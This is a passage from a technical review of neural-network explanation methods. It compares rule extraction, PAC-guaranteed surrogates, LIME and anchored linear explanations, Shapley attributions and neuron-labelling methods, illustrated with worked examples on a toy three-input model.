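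NN2Rules does this layer by layer. For each neuron in the first layer, it finds the combinations of feature values that determine whether the neuron is on or off. Within each combination, the neuron's output is a linear function of the original inputs, so the method can treat the next layer in the same way. At the output, the combinations that lead to a yes become the rules. To keep the search manageable, the method lists features in the same order in every rule, and Lal and Mithal admit that this splits some short rules into several longer ones.

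The full rule list has 100% fidelity. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". That may be true of the older methods it discusses, but it is not true in general. The full list also meets two conditions from *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), which are that some network could obey all the rules and that the rules allow only one output for each input. But rules can meet both conditions without matching the network they are meant to explain. For example, "Yes when x1 = 1, otherwise no" meets both but is wrong about the three-input model.

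Exact explanations are long. Lal and Mithal trained networks with two hidden layers, of six and three neurons, on four public datasets. They kept only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Dataset | Rules in the full list | Rules kept | Fidelity of the kept rules | Their fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
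| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The Adult Income network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its exact rule list is far longer than the network itself, which has fewer than 300 weights, and longer than a list of the 1,793 different kinds of high earner in the training data. Expressing a weighted sum takes many rules when each rule names one value of each feature.

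Lal and Mithal also plot fidelity against the number of rules. They start with an empty list, which classifies every example as no, and add the rules that cover the most training examples first. Fidelity climbs quickly and then levels off. It climbs fastest for Adult Income, where the 553 kept rules are 4% of the full list and reach 99.2% fidelity. It climbs slowest for Cars, where the kept rules are 90% of the list and the other 19 account for the last 5.5 points of fidelity. In their standard versions, Cars and Nursery contain every possible combination of features exactly once, so no test example's combination appears in the training data. The number of training examples a rule covers is therefore a poor guide to how much the rule matters.

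Pruning the list can turn a yes into a no but never the reverse, because any input that no rule covers gets a no. Since every rule in the full list is correct, a reader can rely on every yes from the shortened list.

But the shortened list can hide the network's mistakes. On the Nursery data, which concern admission to nursery school, the kept rules match the network on 98.5% of test examples but on only 53.1% of those it gets wrong. Pruning can only change a yes to a no, so the errors the rules fail to reproduce are all cases where the network wrongly outputs yes. Someone checking the rules for wrongful admissions would overlook nearly half of the network's errors. This barely lowers the overall score because the network is wrong on only 1.2% of examples. A simplified version of TREPAN had almost the same overall fidelity, 98.4%, but matched the network on 87.5% of its errors.

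*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* requires a surrogate's accuracy to be within 3 percentage points of the model's, partly to catch rules that do well on average but badly on hard examples. The shortened Nursery list would pass easily, with 98.5% accuracy against the network's 98.8%. Measuring fidelity separately on the network's errors is a better test, and it takes no extra work when the true labels are available.

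### Which inputs to learn from

A method that queries the network needs a way to choose inputs. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which ignores any connection between features. Suppose x2 and x3 differ in 95% of the data for the three-input model, and each is 1 half the time. Drawn separately, they match half the time. TREPAN would therefore test many of the inputs on which "yes when x1 = 1" fails, although they are rare in the data. This is useful to someone who wants to know what a network does with unusual inputs, but the tree may use some of its few nodes on combinations that never occur, such as an age of five and a mortgage.

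In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) show how much the sample can matter. They surveyed 54 people about 100 Italian recipes and trained a network for each person to predict which of two recipes that person would prefer, with "uncertain" as a third possible answer. They imitated the networks with ILASP, an inductive logic programming system that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. The results cover the ten people whose networks were most accurate.

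Each explanation has at most five rules, and each rule adds a bonus or a penalty to a recipe. In one example, vegetables, meat and difficulty earn a bonus, while stewing and dairy in a first course bring a penalty. The rules have priorities, and the predicted favourite of two recipes is the one with the better total at the highest priority where their totals differ. The explanations are easy to read, but their fidelity was only about 65% to 74% across all the settings.

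The highest fidelity, 73.7%, came from 105 sampled pairs of recipes. With 190 pairs and otherwise identical settings, fidelity on the same test set fell to 65.8%. Fossemò and colleagues compared both samples with the networks' training data and found that the larger sample resembled it less. They think the network may behave less consistently on unfamiliar pairs, and they attribute the difference between the samples to chance. Using more pairs also made the search much slower. The run with 190 pairs took over six hours when the number of features was not reduced.

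Even 73.7% may overstate the fidelity, because precision and recall against the networks' answers, which count false alarms and misses, stayed below 50% in every global test. About 17% of the pairs are labelled "uncertain", an answer that a few bonuses and penalties probably reproduce badly. Fidelity rose to between 84% and 98%, with one or two rules, when each explanation had to cover only slight variations on one pair of recipes.

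### What the tests in a rule refer to

A reader can check a tomato's colour without knowing anything about the network. It is harder to write rules about text that can be checked this way, because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020) addresses this problem for LSTMs that classify documents. Here the LSTM is the model being explained, whereas Hendricks and colleagues added a module to their bird classifier to write the explanations.

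The UNRAVEL method gives each word in a document an importance score based on the LSTM's gradients. These measure how a small change in the word's numerical representation would change the score of the class the LSTM predicted. UNRAVEL averages the importance scores over skipgrams, short sequences that may leave out up to two words, so that "no infection" can stand for "no signs of infection". It keeps the 5,000 most important skipgrams and rounds their scores to five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, with zero for a skipgram that is absent. A standard rule-learning program then builds if-then rules that predict the LSTM's output from these levels.

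The main test used 70,000 artificial documents made of sentences from hospital records. A document counted as a sepsis case if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation without denying them. The baseline used the same kind of rule learner but recorded only whether each skipgram was present. Fidelity here is the macro-F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and gives each class equal weight.

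| Target model | UNRAVEL: fidelity | UNRAVEL: rules | Comparison: fidelity | Comparison: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four LSTMs, artificial documents | 98.2–99.97% | 2–49 | 75.7–84.3% | 26–63 |
| Sepsis, real discharge notes | 97.9% | 16 | 61.7% | 825 |
| Sepsis, other real notes | 77.3% | 196 | did not finish | – |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 80.2% | 87 | 70.3% (Anchors, a different method) | 10 |

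Sushil and colleagues put the margin over the baseline on the artificial documents at nearly 15%, but their figures for the four LSTMs give gaps of 14 to 23 points. The rules for real discharge notes showed that the LSTM was largely picking up direct mentions of sepsis, which would be of little use for patients without a diagnosis.

But the comparison is not quite fair, because the baseline rules used only the text, while UNRAVEL's rules depend on the LSTM's gradients. The test "infection = ++" is true when the gradients make "infection" highly important for the class that the LSTM has just predicted. A reader has to run the LSTM to check this, and the result may already reveal part of the prediction. UNRAVEL's list of two rules matched one LSTM with a score of 99.97%, but the rules only summarise what the LSTM responds to. They can't replace it, because nobody could apply them to a document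 without running it.

The same difficulty affects the method in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, August 2026). It explains a model that classifies linked items, such as papers that cite one another. The model blends each paper's words with those of its neighbours and then applies a linear formula. For each paper, the method finds a minimal set of words that guarantees the predicted class even if any of the other words are removed. Because the formula is linear, the method can check this exactly by removing every other word that helps the class and keeping every one that hurts it. It then fits trees to these sets.

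On benchmark datasets, Cavalcante and Rocha report up to 30.2% higher fidelity and up to 83.8% fewer rules than an earlier method, LogicXGNN. However, a typical test in the rules is whether a word belongs to a given paper's minimal set, and a reader can check this only with the model's weights and its prediction. The guarantee for each set also doesn't apply to the rules, because the trees are fitted to examples in the usual way.

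Surrogates with a simpler vocabulary can do much worse. In *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM*, Gupta, Qureshi and Longo extracted automata from LSTMs that use a day's electricity demand to classify it as belonging to a cold or warm month. They rounded demand to three, five or seven levels, sorted the LSTM's internal states into a few clusters and treated each cluster as one state of the automaton. For each state and level, they kept only the most frequent next state. The LSTMs were about 95% accurate. The best automaton agreed with its LSTM only 58.5% of the time, despite the abstract's claim of "high fidelity". One with three levels agreed 47.6% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

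### What a probabilistic guarantee covers

A score on test data is an estimate, but some methods offer a guarantee. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) explains LSTMs that accept or reject sequences of symbols. Its method, LEXR, produces explanations in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about order. "F a" means that a occurs at some point, "G a" that every symbol is a, and "X b" that the next symbol is b. The formula G(a → X b) means that b immediately follows every a. A user can also use a query to restrict the explanation to certain sequences, such as those that contain b.

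LEXR alternates between proposing and testing. It finds the shortest formula that fits the examples it has so far, then draws a batch of random sequences and compares the formula with the LSTM on each. Any sequence on which they disagree becomes a new example, and the search starts again. LEXR stops when a whole batch passes. In round i the batch contains

(i × ln 2 − ln δ) / ε

sequences, rounded up, where ε is the error the user will tolerate and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is false. With both at 5%, the first batch has 74 sequences and the tenth has 199.

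If a formula disagrees with the LSTM on at least 5% of sequences, the chance that it passes 74 independent tests is at most 0.95^74, or about 2.2%. The batches grow so that the limit on this risk halves each round, which keeps the total risk across all rounds to at most 5%. The user can therefore be 95% confident that the final formula disagrees with the LSTM on less than 5% of sequences, which is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

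Ghosh and Neider tested LEXR on six small LSTMs. One accepts sequences containing a. When the query was for sequences containing b, LEXR returned "a occurs and b occurs" and was right every time. A competing method produced automata that averaged 27 states and 98.5% accuracy. For an LSTM that checks whether parentheses balance, LEXR was fully accurate on nine of twelve queries, with formulas of at most eight parts, while the automata averaged 44 states or more. On the other three queries, LEXR reached its 400-second time limit and averaged about 54% accuracy. A formula returned at the time limit has not passed a full batch, so it doesn't have the guarantee.

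The most useful result, and the kind that defenders of surrogates hope for, came from an LSTM trained on the rule that b follows every a. It scored 100% on its test data, yet LEXR found a sequence that the LSTM accepted even though c followed an a.

The guarantee limits the error rate over all sequences, including those outside the query. If only one sampled sequence in a thousand fits the query, the formula "never accept" is wrong on at most 0.1% of the samples and meets a 5% limit, even if the LSTM accepts every sequence the user asked about. A user interested in rare sequences needs samples that contain many of them.

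Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) add a fidelity guarantee to TREPAN-style decision trees in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. They studied whether four BERT-family language models fill a gap with "she" or "he" in sentences that state when and where a person was born and what they do. The most common rule in the trees was that a nurse is female. They aimed for 90% confidence that a tree disagrees with the model on at most 20% of sentences. Their proof assumes that some tree in the set under consideration matches the model exactly.

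Their template allows only 360 different sentences. Six of their sixteen settings require more samples than that, so running the model on every sentence would have taken less work and given the exact fidelity. The guarantee is more useful when there are too many inputs to list. It doesn't extend to the original TREPAN, which draws a different set of inputs for each node, and Ozaki and colleagues leave that case to future work.

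PAC guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test batch. In the three-input model, the rule "yes when x1 = 1" stays within the 5% error limit when x2 and x3 differ in 95% of inputs, but it is wrong 45% of the time when they differ in only 10%. This error doesn't contradict the proof, which no longer applies after such a shift.

Once someone notices the shift, a new guarantee requires only 59 fresh inputs drawn at random from the new source. If the unchanged rule agrees with the network on all of them, its user can again be 95% confident that it disagrees with the network on less than 5% of inputs from that source.

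## Explaining one prediction with a few weighted inputs

A surrogate for a whole network has to account for every kind of input, but someone whose loan application the network refused usually wants an explanation of that one decision. Advocates of local explanations argue that an account of one prediction can be both short and accurate because it only has to match the network on similar inputs. A function that curves a lot over its whole range may be nearly linear within a small region. Rao proved that the best explanation of a given size is at least as accurate locally as globally, which supports a modest version of this claim but doesn't settle how large the region should be.

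Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the best-known method of this kind. They accept that an explanation is unlikely to be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, so they require only that it match the model's behaviour near the input in question.

### How LIME fits a formula

For a target model f and an input x, LIME looks for the explanation g with the lowest value of

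L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The first term, L, measures how badly g matches f near x, and π_x sets how much each nearby input counts. The second term, Ω, is a penalty for size. Ribeiro and colleagues use weighted sums as explanations and make the penalty zero for up to K inputs and infinite beyond that, so K is a hard limit. LIME then works as follows:

1. It describes x in terms a person can read, whatever the network uses internally. A text becomes a list of the words in it, and an image becomes a set of patches of similar pixels.
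2. It creates neighbours of x by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and runs the target model on each.
3. It gives each neighbour z the weight π_x(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It picks K inputs with lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. It then chooses their weights by least squares, which minimises the sum of π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the neighbours.

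The result is a handful of numbers that a reader can add up, with no second black box. It can be very useful for finding flaws in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. By explaining single predictions, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

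"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words per review, so the words that mattered were known. LIME's ten words included more than 90% of the words the model used, far more than a baseline that kept the ten largest gradients of a smoothed copy of the model. This shows that LIME can find the right inputs in simple models, but it doesn't test the weights or whether the formula predicts what the model does when those inputs change.

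Formulas of this kind can't explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that no set of image patches can explain. Deleting words also never shows the effect of adding one, so the explanation can't include a missing word that would have reversed the prediction.

### The same prediction in two neighbourhoods

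The three-input model outputs yes when x1 = 1 and x2 differs from x3. It outputs yes at (1, 0, 1), and flipping any single input changes the output to no. Suppose we fit a weighted sum to this prediction, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and let every input change in either direction.

Under both weightings below, the inputs vary independently, so each coefficient equals the change in the model's average output when that input goes from 0 to 1. If all eight combinations of input values have equal weight, the average is 0 when x1 = 0 and 0.5 when x1 = 1, so x1's coefficient is 0.5. The average is 0.25 whether x2 is 0 or 1, and the same holds for x3, so both coefficients are zero.

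Now suppose each changed input cuts a neighbour's weight to a quarter. For each input, the neighbours that keep its original value then hold 80% of the total weight. Among neighbours with x2 = 0, the model outputs yes for those where x1 and x3 also keep their values, which hold 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the weight. Among neighbours with x2 = 1, it outputs yes for those where x1 keeps its value and x3 changes, which hold 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the weight. The coefficient of x2 is therefore 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48.

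| Weight of the neighbours | Constant | x1 | x2 | x3 | Formula's value at (1, 0, 1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A quarter for each changed input | −0.29 | 0.68 | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Someone who reads the first formula will conclude that x2 and x3 don't matter, although flipping either one reverses the output. The second formula gives them nearly as much weight as x1. The model and the prediction are the same in both rows, so the explanations differ only because of the choice of neighbourhood. If the weight falls even more steeply, the coefficients approach 1, −1 and 1, which correctly describe the effect of any single flip.

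If we treat values above 0.5 as yes, the second formula matches the model on seven of the eight inputs. It fails on (1, 1, 0), where x2 and x3 have both flipped and still differ. No weighted sum can represent two changes that each reverse the answer alone but cancel out together.

The low R² of the first formula is at least a warning, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing readers an estimate of fidelity on the sampled neighbours. But that estimate applies only to the chosen neighbourhood. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainties. For example, the neighbours are sampled at random, so a second run can produce different weights.

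### Anchoring a formula to the prediction

Both formulas also get the prediction itself wrong, giving 0.50 and 0.87 at (1, 0, 1), where the model outputs 1. The "probabilistic linear explanations" of Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) rule this out. These formulas are "anchored", meaning they must equal the model's output at the input being explained, and they can have at most k non-zero weights. In one example, a model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio takes off 3 points and a short credit history adds 11.

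They judge such a formula by two kinds of error:

- Fidelity error is the average squared gap between the formula and the model over the whole neighbourhood.
- Relevance error covers only the neighbours to which the formula gives the same value as the original input, and measures how far the model's output on them differs from its output on the original. For a yes-or-no model, it is the share of them that get a different answer.

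Relevance is closer to what a customer wants to know. A customer whose explanation cites income and debt might naturally ask how often the model treats people with the same income and debt differently.

We can compute both for the three-input model with a limit of one input and the steeper of the two weightings. The best formula without an anchor is 0.68 × x1, with an average squared error of 0.174. The best anchored formula is x1, or "yes when x1 = 1", with an error of 0.256, so anchoring reduces fidelity here. Both formulas single out the neighbours with x1 = 1, and the model outputs no for 32% of these by weight, so both have a relevance error of 0.32.

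The figures 0.256 and 0.32 are connected. All of the anchored formula's mistakes fall on inputs with x1 = 1, which hold 80% of the weight, and 0.256 / 0.8 = 0.32. Koriche and colleagues prove a general version of this for neighbourhoods in which each changed input multiplies the weight by e^(−σ):

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

An anchored formula gives every singled-out neighbour the model's original output, so its errors there are exactly the cases where the model's output has changed. Those errors are part of the fidelity error, so the relevance error is at most the fidelity error divided by the share of weight on the singled-out neighbours. Each of the k inputs keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), which limits how small that share can be. For five inputs, the relevance error is at most about 4.8 times the fidelity error at σ = 1 and 1.3 times at σ = 3.

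The lemma is useful because relevance is hard to optimise directly. A search has to choose the inputs and also count outcomes over an exponential number of neighbours, which Koriche and colleagues prove is intractable in general for neural networks. Fidelity, by contrast, needs only a random sample. A low fidelity error guarantees a low relevance error, but the relevance error can also be low when the fidelity error is high.

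### How anchored formulas compare with LIME

Koriche and colleagues trained small neural networks on 16 public datasets and explained ten predictions from each, using five weights, 5,000 sampled neighbours and σ = 1. They found anchored formulas with two methods, an exact solver limited to two minutes per prediction and a much faster approximate method, which gave almost the same results. The table shows the solver's errors on fresh neighbours for six of the datasets.

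| Dataset | Fidelity error: LIME | Fidelity error: anchored | Relevance error: LIME | Relevance error: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Adult (income) | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Nomao (records of places) | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| Medical Charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
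| Cancer drug response | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.038 |

LIME often has the lower fidelity error, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. The differences are less certain than they appear, because each average covers only ten predictions and the errors vary a lot between them. For example, LIME's average of 0.405 on Nomao has a standard deviation of 0.244.

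None of LIME's 160 formulas was anchored. The average gap between the formula and the model's output ranged from 0.026 on Medical Charges to 0.783 on Nomao, on a scale where the two classes are −1 and +1. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was more than 1, enough to put the formula on the wrong side of the midpoint. LIME's advantage in fidelity increased with the gap, with a correlation of 0.92. This fits the one-input example, where removing the anchor cut the error from 0.256 to 0.174.

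Koriche and colleagues also blame the missing anchor for LIME's higher relevance error, and say that no amount of data can make up for it. On four datasets, their methods did better with 100 sampled neighbours than LIME with 100,000. But the missing anchor can't be the direct cause. Multiplying all of LIME's weights by the same number would anchor its formula, unless the formula's value or the model's output is zero. The same neighbours would still be singled out, so the relevance error wouldn't change. The difference must come from which inputs LIME picks, although requiring an anchor during the search may well lead to better picks.

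A bigger problem is the neighbourhood that both methods used. Koriche and colleagues turn each numerical attribute into four yes-or-no indicators, one per range of values, and create neighbours by flipping indicators independently. At σ = 1, each indicator flips 27% of the time. Exactly one of an attribute's four indicators should be on, but this holds in only about 40% of neighbours. In the rest, the attribute falls in two ranges at once or in none. Their California housing data have eight such attributes, so only about one neighbour in 1,500 describes a district that could exist. The errors on that dataset therefore reflect almost entirely how the network treats impossible inputs. Koriche and colleagues leave neighbourhoods that follow the real data to future work, and they admit that their limit applies to indicators, although readers think in attributes.

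### Sentences and prototypes

A few weighted words can be a poor guide to a long text. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, use whole sentences instead. Their method, ProtoSurE, explains language models that classify text. It fits one surrogate to many texts, as rule and tree methods do, but for each prediction the reader sees the sentences of that text and what each contributed:

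1. It splits the text into sentences at the punctuation marks.
2. A pre-trained neural network, the encoder, turns each word into a list of numbers. A trained attention layer combines these into one list per sentence, with more weight on the words that a separate attribution method found important to the target model.
3. It compares each sentence with a set of prototypes. These start as the centres of clusters of training sentences and shift during training. The training sentence nearest to a prototype serves as its label.
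4. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight for each class and adds up the results.

In Wei and colleagues' example, a hotel review includes the sentence "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable." This sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The positive score totals 2.02, compared with 0.45 for the negative class.

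ProtoSurE learns from the target model's answers and needs no true labels. Wei and colleagues tested it on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two Llama models, a Qwen and a Mistral) and four datasets (film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints). The surrogate agreed with the target model on 89.6% of texts on average. In the detailed results for three of the models, agreement ranged from 98.6% for Qwen on hotel reviews to 70.2% for the smaller Llama on encyclopedia entries.

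High agreement is weaker evidence here than it seems, because a language model and an unrelated classifier that each classify 95% of hotel reviews correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, however differently they work. The information about which words influenced the target model's predictions also added little. For the larger Llama, it raised average agreement from 91.1% to 91.9%.

Deleting sentences tests more directly whether the target model depends on them. Across the twelve detailed combinations of model and dataset, deleting the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest lowered the target model's score by 0.175 on average, compared with 0.138 for integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method. For GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews, however, deleting ProtoSurE's sentences made almost no difference. The score fell by only 0.005, although this was still the best result among the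 methods tested.

ProtoSurE's encoder counts as an added learned module. It is a trained network that people can't read, and the explanation depends on it. A reader can check that 0.92 × 0.95 is about 0.87, but can't check the 0.92. The encoder might have scored the sentence highly mainly because it is enthusiastic, even though the label suggests the reason was cleanliness. The attention layer raises the same problem. ProtoSurE does avoid one risk of text generators, since every sentence it shows comes from the input or the training data.

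An encoder that counted words from a fixed list would be readable, though it might match the target model less well. The five encoders that Wei and colleagues compared are all neural networks. Their average agreement varied only from 88.8% to 89.5%, but two encoders with the same agreement could still match a sentence to different prototypes and so give different explanations.

The number of prototypes also affects readability. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000, and most of their faithfulness measures improved as the number increased. Every sentence has some similarity to every prototype, so the hotel example shows only the largest match for each sentence.

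### Full attributions and their top few inputs

Gradient and Shapley methods give every input a score rather than fitting a short formula to the model's behaviour. Someone usually shortens the list of scores afterwards.

UNRAVEL used gradients to score words. Gradients are computed directly from the network, so there is no neighbourhood to choose. But they describe only the effect of very small changes to the input, and a word is either in a text or not, so a word's gradient may be a poor estimate of the effect of deleting it.

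Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among players. SHAP, the best-known version for predictions, divides the difference between a model's output and a reference value. For the three-input model, the reference can be the average output over all eight inputs, which is 0.25. As the values of (1, 0, 1) are revealed one at a time, each can change the expected output. An input's contribution is the change it makes, averaged over every possible order. This is 0.33 for x1 and 0.21 each for x2 and x3. The contributions add up to 0.75, the difference between 0.25 and the model's output of 1.

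Least squares on the same eight equally weighted inputs gave x2 and x3 weights of zero. Shapley values give them credit because, in some orders of adding the inputs, one of them comes last and determines the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* explains that calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's expected output for every subset of inputs. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion subsets.

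The result also depends on how the method fills in values it hasn't yet revealed. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) calls one approach true to the data and another true to the model. Suppose x2 and x3 always differ in the data. The first approach fills in only combinations that occur in the data, so x1 gets the full 0.5 by which the output exceeds the new average, and x2 and x3 get zero. The second draws missing values without regard to the revealed ones, so x1 gets 0.42 and x2 and x3 get 0.04 each.

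Shapley values always add up to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such methods therefore pass any test of whether the values add up, so passing is no evidence of fidelity. Koriche and colleagues note that the values no longer add up when the explanation shows only some of the inputs. If a reader sees only the top input of the three, x1 with 0.33, the explanation accounts for an output of 0.58, although the model's output is 1. LIME limits the number of inputs before it fits the weights, so the weights are at least fitted to the inputs it keeps.

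Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also check a shortened list, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines versions of both for the top k inputs. Their results depend on the value that replaces a removed input. If that value is 0 in the three-input example, removing x1 changes the output to no, a perfect result for comprehensiveness. Keeping only x1 gives (1, 0, 0), which also changes the output to no, the worst possible result for sufficiency. If x3 were replaced with 1 instead, the output would stay yes and sufficiency would be perfect too.

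*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* instead removes the top inputs, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. This test avoids running a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but the result describes the new model rather than the original. If x2 and x3 always differ in the data, a model retrained without them can be just as accurate, even though the original reverses its answer whenever x1 = 1 and one of them flips.

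## Describing the model's own neurons and circuits

A short list of weighted inputs can describe how a network's output depends on its input, but it leaves out every step in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, think an explanation should consist of those steps. It would describe what individual parts of the target model respond to and how they affect one another, without using a surrogate model. Anyone with access to the network could also check the explanation by changing those parts and observing the effects.

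A network's neurons and circuits are hard to read because nobody designed them to be readable. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, whatever the neurons end up responding to. Someone who explains a network by describing these parts still has to decide which ones to show and what to call them, and both decisions can reduce fidelity.

### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether single neurons in image classifiers correspond to things people have words for. They studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron applies the same weights at every position in an image, so that its activity forms a map. Their method trains nothing:

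1. It runs the network on Broden, a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel.
2. It finds the level that the neuron's activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The neuron counts as "on" at those positions and "off" everywhere else.
3. It scores each concept by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of positions where the neuron is on and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.
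4. It labels the neuron with the highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues asked paid raters whether automatic and human-written labels described the image patches that most activated each neuron. They compared only neurons for which people had already written a label that raters accepted. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that matter there.

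They also tested whether single neurons are the right things to label by replacing the 256 neurons of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them. An adjustment to the next layer can cancel this change exactly, leaving the network's outputs the same. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so single neurons in this network are much better units of explanation than arbitrary mixtures. The experiment also shows that two networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in how readable their internals are.

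### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

One word is often too crude to describe a neuron. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) allow labels that combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and look for the formula with the highest IoU.

The table below shows the arithmetic for a neuron that is active at three of six image positions. The pattern of overlaps comes from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), but the concept names are invented.

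| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron is on | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Wheel | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Red | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Car | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Wheel AND red | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Wheel OR (car AND NOT red) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The neuron is on and a wheel is present at two positions, and at least one of these is true at four positions, so "wheel" scores 2/4. Adding "red" removes the false alarm at position 4. The best formula with up to three concepts includes that false alarm as a trade-off for covering position 3.

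Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts, which combine into too many formulas to try one by one. They used beam search, which starts with the best single concepts, extends each by one more concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. Beam search can miss the best formula. In the example, "car AND NOT red" scores 1/3, so a search that kept two formulas at each step would discard it and finish with a score of 0.67.

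On the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. Network Dissection labels one of these neurons "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raises the IoU to 0.12, and a ten-concept formula raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula covers pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excludes football fields. It describes the neuron much better than "bullring", but formulas of this length for the whole layer would contain about 5,000 concepts in total.

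Even the improved scores are low, but a low IoU alone doesn't show whether a label is wrong or merely too broad. Two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.099 if they share 18% of their area. The IoU is also about 0.1 if the neuron is on only where the formula is true, but in just a tenth of those places. The fixed threshold makes the second case likely for common concepts. If a concept covers 5% of all positions and the neuron is on at 0.5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.1.

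Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Some of the meaningful formulas still need interpreting. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

They also applied the method to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Many of its neurons were crude shortcuts. One, for example, favours "contradiction" when the first sentence mentions a man and the second doesn't. The image classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with high-scoring formulas (a correlation of 0.31), but the sentence model was less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). Short formulas can therefore expose a model's flaws well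 while fitting its better reasoning poorly.

### Better searches and wider coverage

La Rosa and Gilpin later improved the search so that it is certain to find the best formula. For every partial formula, they calculate a ceiling on the IoU that any extension of it could reach, and they discard the formula if that ceiling is below a score they already know they can achieve. On Broden this takes about an hour and a half per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search. Beam search had returned something other than the best formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in a second and 39% in a third. But the gains were small, so a bad search was not the main reason for the low scores. For the affected neurons in the first network, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

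Some of their corrections matter to a reader even though they leave the score unchanged. Beam search labelled one neuron "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". No image in the data shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data give no reason to apply the dining room exception to ball pits. The alternative "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has exactly the same IoU, but it makes the opposite prediction for an image of a ball pit in a dining room.

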